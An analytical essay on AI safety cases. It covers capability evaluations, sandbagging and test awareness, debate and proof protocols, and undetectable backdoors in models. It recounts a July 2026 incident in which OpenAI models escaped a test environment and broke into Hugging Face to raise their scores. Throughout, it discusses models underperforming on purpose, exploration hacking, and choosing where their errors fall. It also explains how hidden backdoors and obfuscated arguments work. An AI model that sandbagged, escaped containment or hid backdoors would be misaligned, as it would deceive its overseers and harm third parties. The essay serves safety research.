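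Evaluators rarely know how much ability they have missed. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added that it was not highly confident in how well it had elicited them. Criminals or customers may also find better ways to use a model after its release. Google acknowledges in its current safety framework that others may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing the risk.

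**When the model is not trying.** Sandbagging does more damage to the calculation. Suppose an evaluator starts with three possibilities in mind. The model may be unable to do the task, it may be able to do it half the time and try, or it may have the same ability and fail on purpose. The starting percentages below are invented:

| Possibility | Before the test | Chance of 300 failures | After the test |
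|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Able and trying | 9% | about 1 in 10^90 | practically 0% |
| Able and sandbagging | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The test rules out a model that has the capability and tries to use it, but it can't distinguish a model that lacks the capability from one that sandbags, because both would fail. Inability was 90 times as likely as sandbagging before the test and still is afterwards, and another million failures would not change that ratio. If the evaluator had started at 20% for sandbagging instead of 1%, the test could not have brought that probability below 20%.

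Sandbagging also removes the apparent redundancy in DeepMind's argument, whose conclusion holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But both findings come from the same kind of test, and a model that sandbagged on one would have reason to sandbag on the other, so the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10%.

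### Looking for sandbagging

The simplest way to look for sandbagging is to read what the model writes while it works. Google ran automated checks on Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts in every risk area and had people read some of the transcripts from the tests of AI research skills and misalignment. Google found no examples of sandbagging, but in a number of transcripts the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one it wrote, "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In another it noticed discrepancies and carried on without mentioning them.

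How much this reassures us depends on whether a sandbagging model would write its plan down. Google argues that Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning is an accurate record for tasks that require reasoning. Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the final answer, and with minor exceptions it did not reward the model for the content of its reasoning during training. This is a fair argument about long, complicated schemes, but a model can fail a task on purpose by making a plausible mistake or stopping a little early, which requires hardly any written reasoning.

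*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* provides direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. It reports on simulated workplaces in which Gemini models had opportunities to misbehave. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system running the scenarios actively tried to provoke them. When a model recognised that a scenario was a test, it usually acted more safely, but sometimes it misbehaved because of that recognition. The experiments measured the models' tendencies rather than their capabilities, so they are not evidence of sandbagging. They do show that a model can recognise a test and that this can change the result, which is the part of sandbagging that outsiders might have thought far-fetched.

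Developers now routinely consider this possibility. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators can try to remove sandbagging instead of looking for signs of it. They train the model further on tasks like those in the test, either by showing it correct solutions or by rewarding it each time it succeeds. A model that already has the skill should need little training before its score rises sharply. The training changes the model's behaviour directly, so it may work even if the model knows it is being tested. A low score after a serious attempt at this training is therefore much better evidence of inability than a low score before it.

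Each version of the method has a weakness. Training with rewards reinforces only successes, so it has nothing to reinforce if a model deliberately fails every time. Training on correct solutions avoids this problem, but evaluators may be unable or unwilling to write solutions for the most worrying tasks. A model trained on one set of tasks may also still sandbag on another.

A higher score after training is ambiguous as well, because the training may have taught the model something new. If so, the score overstates how dangerous the model is, which is a safer error in a safety case than understating it. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's case included no measure of this kind and no argument that would rule out sandbagging, although DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a defeater.

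### "It cannot sandbag" is another inability claim

A developer who answers that the model is incapable of sandbagging is making another claim that the model lacks a capability, and has to support that claim with evidence too. If the evidence is another test, it counts only if the model did not sandbag on that test, and using a further test to show this raises the same problem again, without end.

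To sandbag, a model needs enough situational awareness to recognise that it is in a test and work out what result would suit it. The reviewers therefore complain that DeepMind's case assumes the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the case is trying to show. Anthropic's pilot report has a similar structure. It considers whether deception could have distorted the finding that the model has no consistent dangerous goals, and one of the points it discusses is the model's limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation.

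The regress would matter less if models learned to sandbag only after they acquired dangerous skills. If every model could break into a company's network well before it could hide this in a test, a developer who tested each new model would see the first successes while models could not yet hide them. If models learned to sandbag first, they could hide the dangerous skill as soon as they acquired it.

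The little evidence we have suggests, worryingly, that models can recognise a test before they gain the capability that DeepMind's situational awareness tests measure. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 3 of the 11 tests, yet in some transcripts it correctly guessed that it was being tested. Recognising a test isn't the same as planning to fail it, and Google found no sign of such a plan. But developers can no longer argue that a bad score on situational awareness shows that a model can't sandbag.

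Only evidence that does not depend on the model's effort can end the regress. Training the model on the test comes close to providing such evidence. Methods that examine a model's internal workings, which the reviewers would have liked to see, might also come close, but a developer would first have to show that these methods detect sandbagging when it happens.

### The breach of July 2026

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a problem OpenAI had in July 2026 with models that were trying too hard to get a high score, the opposite of sandbagging. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". The environment had one limited connection, to an internal service for downloading approved software.

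The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get into other OpenAI systems and then onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and obtained information that improved their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models had carried it out.

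OpenAI's containment depended on the claim that the models could not find a way through the one service they could reach, but the test was meant to measure how good they were at this kind of task. Testing a dangerous skill safely therefore requires knowing some upper limit on the skill before the test begins, and evaluators who already had reliable evidence for that limit would hardly need the test.

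This is another reason to rely on access assumptions where possible. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because it allowed a connection for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from such environments before, and that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". The employee also said that models under evaluation ran on a system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. This may help explain why the attack could continue over a weekend.

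We should be careful about inferring the models' abilities from this incident, because when Booth wrote, OpenAI had not said how long the models ran, what instructions they had, or whether they worked together. The incident does show that at least one containment assumption at a leading developer was false, and that the developer learned this because the models succeeded, not from a test designed to check the assumption.

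### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Even if a developer solves all these problems and proves that today's model lacks some skill, the proof is little evidence about next year's model. Suppose a safety case claims that no existing model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, because each of the best models was run 300 times against a simulated network of this kind and none succeeded. If a model released eight months later breaks in on its first attempt, the claim is no longer true, although the evidence for it was good. The earlier failures would have given no warning, since a model scores zero whether it is far from succeeding or very close.

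**Margins and retesting.** Developers try to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for progress between assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds, which should signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a score of 60 marks the danger, scores rise by at most 5 points a month, and assessments take place every four months. The alert threshold then has to be 40 or lower. Cryptographers similarly choose longer keys than today's attacks require, but nobody can calculate how fast a model's scores will rise. Google says it may lower its thresholds or test more often if progress outruns the margin. The method works best for scores that climb steadily, and would miss a skill whose score jumped from zero to nearly perfect between two assessments.

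Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Lighter tests therefore have to detect the improvement first. For example, most of the Gemini 3 Pro results come from a similar earlier version, and Google concluded from a comparison of general capabilities that the final version was not materially different.

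**What should void a case.** DeepMind expected its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not connect that period to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues object that the company was meanwhile working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence made the model safe. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, as do planning and the ability to understand what other people believe. They want a safety case to list the events that end its validity, including:

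- an update to the model
- a jump in capability during routine testing
- a wider deployment
- new information about threats

Such a list should also include changes around the model. Engineers may connect it to better tools, give it a longer memory or learn to write better instructions. A claim that the model lacks a capability can therefore become outdated even if its weights stay the same, just as a cipher can become insecure when somebody finds a better attack.

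By April 2026, Google had changed how it uses the two capabilities from DeepMind's case. In the new framework, a model reaches a "tracked" level when it has enough stealth and situational awareness to make a loss of human control possible. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, and can take into account both its own defences and the model's propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave. This is a sensible plan for models that are too capable for the inability argument, but to the extent that it relies on propensities, the assurance again depends on the model's intentions.

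### A second attempt, for a robot maker

In August 2026 some of the reviewers tried to use DeepMind's case in practice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that makes robots that work alongside people. The company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. In most safety-critical industries, the supplier of a component provides a safety case for it, and the customer builds on that.

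DeepMind's case did not transfer, because it assumed Google's own oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't receive with the product. Its threshold for severe harm was also far too high for a robot maker that has to prevent single deaths, and several defeaters remained unanswered. The follow-up concludes that DeepMind's argument was a control argument, because it only works if somebody is monitoring the model.

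The imaginary company made the much more specific claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one injury. Within this total, scheming may account for at most 1 in 40,000. No company could confirm the limit for scheming by waiting to see whether harm occurs, since that would take about 120,000 three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years.

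The claim covers one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent immediately loses the right to add code to the product and may only propose changes until the company has repeated its checks. This is stricter than relying only on the case's three-month expiry date.

The team kept DeepMind's inability argument as one of three supports for the claim, but found so many defeaters that it plans to remove it. The other two supports are physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. The August follow-up states an adversary model for the checks, of the kind used in cryptography. In this model, the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole codebase and the review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but cannot alter the system that checks its work. Most of the evidence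 that these checks would succeed does not exist yet, so the team also changed the decision that the case was meant to support, from whether the company should use the agent to whether it should pay for further development.

The team still thinks an inability case that doesn't rely on assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers. But since the July breach, it expects such arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They remain more plausible for smaller and older models, whose abilities many people have had time to explore, if the customer can stop the supplier from updating them.

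## Guarantees that do not depend on how capable the model is

When a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer needs a guarantee that holds however skilled the model is. The keypad had one, since a blind guesser opens the door with probability 3 in 10,000 no matter how clever she is. Theoretical computer scientists have proved such guarantees for a situation closer to AI oversight, in which we have to decide whether to believe a claim from a powerful party we don't trust.

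### An all-powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has modest computing power but can ask random questions. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true statement if the prover follows the rules. Soundness means the verifier rarely accepts a false statement, whatever the prover does.

A well-known example by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson concerns graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renumbering its dots. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover only has to show us the renumbering. Proving that they are not isomorphic looks harder, because 100 dots have about 10^158 renumberings and nobody can go through them all. But a prover can convince a verifier like this:

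1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renumbers its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she chose.
4. They repeat this with new coin flips, and she accepts only if he is right every time.

If the graphs really differ, the prover receives a graph that matches only one of them, so with enough computing power he always answers correctly.

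Suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are chains of four dots, 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3. There are 12 ways to number such a chain, and after a random renumbering all 12 are equally likely, whichever graph the verifier chose. The prover therefore has a 50% chance of naming the graph the verifier chose. His chance of passing all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the coin flips are random and secret and that the verifier's computer works properly. It holds however skilled the prover is, because the graph he receives contains no information about the coin flip. Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long.

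### Provers with limited computing power

An argument system is similar to an interactive proof, but it uses fewer resources and is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed the classic method in the 1990s. The prover first encodes a proof so that, if the statement is false, errors appear in so many places that a verifier will probably find one by reading a few bits. The prover sends the verifier a short hash of the whole encoded proof. The verifier then picks a few places at random, and the prover reveals the bits there, along with evidence that they match the hash.

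A prover with unlimited computing power could cheat by finding different texts with the same hash, then choosing which one to claim he had written after seeing the verifier's questions. Soundness therefore relies on the assumption that no efficient program can find such texts.

In return, argument systems can be much faster. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols of both kinds for similar tasks. The number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation in the protocols that are sound against unlimited provers, but is constant in one of the argument systems. Argument systems are already widely used in practice, but a developer who relies on one against a very capable model also assumes that the model won't find a better attack on the hash function.

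### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians have a simpler way to trust a proof without trusting its author. They can write it in Lean, a proof assistant like the one Nowak used to check the ElGamal proof. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, whether the author is a careful mathematician or an AI system trying to deceive us.

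OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 shows why this is useful, because an AI system generated it and few experts expected the result. According to Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the exponent has been formalised in Lean. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof without reading it still relies on three assumptions:

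- **The checker.** The kernel has no flaw that lets a false proof through, and the computer runs it correctly.
- **The axioms.** The author hasn't slipped in an unproved assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.
- **The statement.** The formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

The last of these needs human judgement. The exponent is, roughly, the smallest number ω for which about n^ω arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two n-by-n matrices. To state this in Lean, somebody has to define what counts as an operation, what kind of numbers the matrices contain, and what "about" means for large n. Lean's main library also has conventions that may surprise a newcomer, such as that dividing by zero gives zero. A careless definition can therefore lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and a dishonest author could do this deliberately. Readers have to check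 the definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Safety questions are much harder to state. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and those two conditions are enough for sorting. To prove that a patch contains no backdoor, the company would have to define everything its software must never do. To prove that medical advice will not hurt anyone, it would need a formal definition of harm and a model of how patients respond.

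### When the answer depends on human judgement

Interactive proofs have the same limitation, because they require an exact mathematical description of the task. Researchers represent human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Chen and colleagues explain why a single prover can't always convince a verifier when the task involves an oracle. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if an expert would approve every one. If the prover lies about one clause, the verifier can reliably catch the lie only by asking the expert about nearly all of them.

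Their solution works for tasks whose outcome changes only if a substantial share of the expert's answers change. If the prover has to lie about more than 1% of the answers to change the outcome, a verifier who checks 500 at random will miss every lie with probability below 0.7%. (The full protocol must also stop him from misreporting which questions the task involves.)

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume this kind of robustness, since human judgement is error-prone anyway. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but someone who wants to cause harm through a contract needs only one bad clause. Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks more robust by asking several experts about each clause. This doesn't help against deliberate harm, because a lie about one clause still affects only a tiny share of the answers.

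### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI to point out the first one's lies. The two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question that is too big for her. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, although there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes this, and Alice has to divide up her total:

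1. She says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second number.
2. She says that there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second number.
3. She says that there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the second number.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

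Alice's numbers have to add up at every step, so if her total is false, she must also lie about one of the halves. For all numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes about a hundred steps, and the judge tests only one number for primality.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can correctly settle every problem in the class covered by Shamir's theorem, with a judge who needs only a reasonable amount of time. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when the judge can consult an oracle. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge evaluates the final step correctly. For example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and for large numbers this means counting the primes himself.

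With real models and human judges, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two AI agents chose the pixels to support rival answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

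Chen and colleagues object that one model may be more capable than the other and that both may be untruthful. The models may also cooperate, for example when one copy of a model reviews code written by another copy. If Bob never challenges Alice, the judge learns nothing from the debate.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

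A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: that it has no prime factor below some number X, and that it has none above X. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If they keep dividing the range until the judge can check each claim, nearly all the claims will be true.

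Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who might notice that a proof about the fast test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates. In their general recipe for these arguments, the dishonest debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and he never needs to know which steps are false.

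Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in a million is flawed, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. When she misses it, every step she checked seems correct, so she can't tell the argument from an honest one of the same length. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite a few flaws.

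### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by requiring one debater to write out every step. The other debater points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps to answer a question that takes T steps of reasoning. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, and the honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Of the debate results, this comes closest to a guarantee that doesn't depend on how capable the dishonest model is.

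The theorem requires the model to be able to produce an argument that a patient human could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning was short. The honest debater must also predict human judgements very accurately. The protocol uses copies of the debaters that can't communicate, so that one debater can question a copy of the other about earlier statements.

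Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover cases in which people don't always give the same answer. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out badly designed studies. It might estimate that 75% of people would see a serious flaw in one study. If the other debater disputes this, the judge asks enough people to check whether the estimate is about right.

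The number of people she has to ask is constant, but it can be huge. It depends on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when people's judgements change slightly. With the constants in the paper, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A better proof might lower this number, but until then the theorem mainly shows that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, with slightly different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

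Lean can't check whether real judges behave as the theorem assumes. The theorem allows for random disagreement, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain questions. A debater who knew about such a weakness could steer the debate towards those questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to breaking arguments into parts, but gave the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob put too high or too low, and they repeat the process with it. Alice earns points for correctly identifying errors in his estimates.

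Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find.

The theorem guarantees that if Alice is honest and her argument meets certain conditions, she earns at least a known minimum, however powerful a dishonest Bob is. It also guarantees that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average score down to roughly what her correct answers have earned. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor.

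The first part requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small chances of error in the subclaims can cause only a proportionally small chance of error in the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim is false with probability at most 20%, even if the errors are linked. A long mathematical proof that fails if any one step fails is very unstable. The protocol rejects arguments that have no stable version, even if they are correct.

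This theorem holds however capable Alice is, but only if Bob has more computing power than she does. The bound on how much more he needs can be enormous. With five levels of subclaims and the same stability as in the drug example, concluding that Alice is right at least 95% of the time requires a bound that includes a factor of about 170 billion, among other factors. Bob might need far less in practice, but the proof doesn't show this, as with the loose reductions that Koblitz and Menezes criticise.

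An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as coauthors. The Lean proof checker would have rejected a proof of the false version.

### Where the errors fall

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, wants to use such theorems in safety cases. In a post on its research plans, the institute's alignment team describes "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a certain property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network size. The team wants to combine these proofs with experiments because it thinks that tests of current models are too weak on their own and that complete formal verification is probably unrealistic.

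For debate, a developer would have to show that training taught the models to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the models will behave similarly after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

A model could undermine the first by exploration hacking, which means avoiding its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. This resembles sandbagging in a capability test. Consistent human errors could undermine the second. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, says that all the debate protocols so far are "insufficient in at least some way".

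The team's most important warning about the fourth is that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where its errors occur. Theorems about learning typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small share of errors, and treat those errors as random.

Suppose a coding assistant gives a million answers a year and is wrong in 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Suppose also that 100 of the answers are critical, because a mistake in any of them would expose customer records. If the errors fall at random, the company can expect about 0.1 critical mistakes a year, or one every ten years. A model that chooses its errors can get all 100 critical answers wrong and make the other 900 errors elsewhere. A guarantee of a 0.1% error rate holds in both cases. This is Anderson and Needham's distinction between Murphy's computer and Satan's again, but here the guarantee itself allows the adversary to choose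 which answers are wrong.

UK AISI suggests continuing to train the model after release, and averaging many outputs so that no decision depends on a single answer. It does not consider these a complete solution where one dishonest answer could be disastrous. Developers also can't always rely on examining the model for rare situations in which it would misbehave, because cryptographers have shown that finding them can be impossible in practice.

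### Backdoors that an examiner cannot find

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The main example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, such as a different last digit in the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

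Their first construction works with any such model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks for a valid signature hidden in the least significant digits of an application. If the component finds one, it changes the decision. Otherwise, the original decision stands. A bank that can only submit test applications would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. Someone who inspected the network might still find the component.

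The second construction withstands even that inspection, though only for certain simple networks. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and changes only the random numbers that training starts from. The bank may examine the data, the random numbers and every weight. To distinguish this network from one trained honestly, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. According to UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the method needs a network with a special mathematical structure based on cosines, and it is an open question whether a more general method exists.

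A hard problem limits the attacker in encryption, but here it limits the defender, who doesn't have enough computing power to expose the backdoor. A much faster method for solving lattice problems would therefore harm people who rely on lattice-based encryption but might help people who examine models.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an efficient attacker without the secret key can find input changes that work even better than the backdoor in the 2022 lattice construction. Their own construction gives the key holder a real advantage, for networks whose first layer compresses the input with a fixed random matrix. The trainer chooses a secret change z, then draws the matrix so that it nearly cancels z. Adding z to any input then barely affects the output, even if the input now looks completely different. An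 attacker could use this to make a harmful file look like a harmless one.

Even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish this network from an honest one, because honest networks of this type also have inputs that nearly cancel. The trainer of this network already knows such an input. Finding one without help is only computationally hard, so an unlimited attacker could do it by trying every possibility. The secrecy guarantee also requires the first layer to compress its input heavily, by about 10,000-fold (ignoring logarithmic factors) to keep the examiner's advantage to about 1%.

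Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended provable undetectability to several standard kinds of image classifier in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They added a faint pattern to some of the weights and hid it under random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof compares the altered model with a clean model with similar noise added, so it covers examiners who see only the finished model, but not those who can compare it with the original weights.

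### What poisoned data cannot hide

These backdoors require control over the training process or the weights. An attacker who can only supply training examples seems weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, if the rule affects training only through the examples' labels.

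The proof is that if training on the poisoned examples taught the model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, while with a hard key both did no better than chance.

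But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an attacker can keep these rare. Kaneko accepts that getting these examples is a separate problem. The result shows that the defender could reconstruct the rule from enough examples, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice the backdoor.

Narrowing the threat still helps. A bank that buys a model from an untrusted company is fully exposed to the 2022 construction, but a developer that trains its own model with random numbers it generated itself is not. Poisoned data may still have given the developer's model a trigger.

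### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to check whether any are there. It builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting programs that give wrong answers to some inputs.

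A toy case shows the idea. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by 3 and keep the last two digits, so that 37 becomes 11. An attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 37 but for no other number from 0 to 99. Instead of asking about 37 directly, we choose a random number, say 68:

1. We add it to 37, which gives 105, and keep the last two digits, 05. The model answers 15.
2. We ask about 68. The model answers 04.
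3. We subtract, and 15 − 4 = 11 is the correct answer for 37.

Each question on its own is equally likely to be about any of the 100 numbers, so it hits the corrupted one with probability 1%. The final answer is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%. We can repeat the procedure with new random choices and take the most common answer. The procedure works whichever number the attacker corrupted, and we don't need to find out which.

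Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for certain yes-or-no functions. They assume nothing about the attacker's skill or the model's internal workings, only that the model is accurate on average, which the user can test.

The proofs do assume a lot about the task. We could recover the answer for 37 because multiplication by 3 relates it to the answers for other numbers. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deciding whether a patch is safe, so we can't replace one patch with several random ones and combine the verdicts. The method also assumes that the model is a fixed function, but an AI agent that remembers earlier questions might detect that they are related and change its answers.

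### Is cryptography independent of intelligence?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", as long as the hardness assumptions are true and nobody leaks the keys.

If the hardness assumption is true, the guarantee holds however capable the adversary is, because no amount of intelligence will find an efficient attack that doesn't exist. But the only evidence for hardness assumptions is that nobody has found an attack, so relying on them is riskier against a more intelligent adversary.

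Wang and colleagues then conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break such a system only by trying every key. This does not follow, and it is false for the systems they mention, which rely on factoring and elliptic curves. They calculate that eight billion 128-core computers would need about 6 × 10^47 years to try every 256-bit key. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published method for ordinary computers needs only about 2^128 steps, which would take those computers about 3.5 billion years at the same speed. That is still far too long to be useful, but if the rumoured attack on elliptic curves is real, the same computers could carry it out in less than five hours. These times differ only because some methods are better than others, and we would expect an intelligent adversary to find better methods.

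Some guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is. No amount of computation helps an adversary break the one-time pad or the graph protocol, so neither needs a hardness assumption. Both still need secret random numbers and a correctly working device.

Wang and colleagues also make non-cryptographic assumptions. The AI must run on a different device from the system it could damage. They assume it can attack through software and networks, including software attacks on hardware, but not through hardware directly. People must also be able to write safety rules that would prevent serious harm to society if enforced perfectly.

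The assumption about rules is the hardest to reconcile with a claim about unlimited intelligence. A more intelligent AI can think of more ways to cause harm that no rule forbids, so human-written rules become less likely to be sufficient as the AI improves. Wang and colleagues reply that the rules only have to cover current and near-future risks, because people can update them. That works for dangers that people foresee or that first appear in a form mild enough to learn from.
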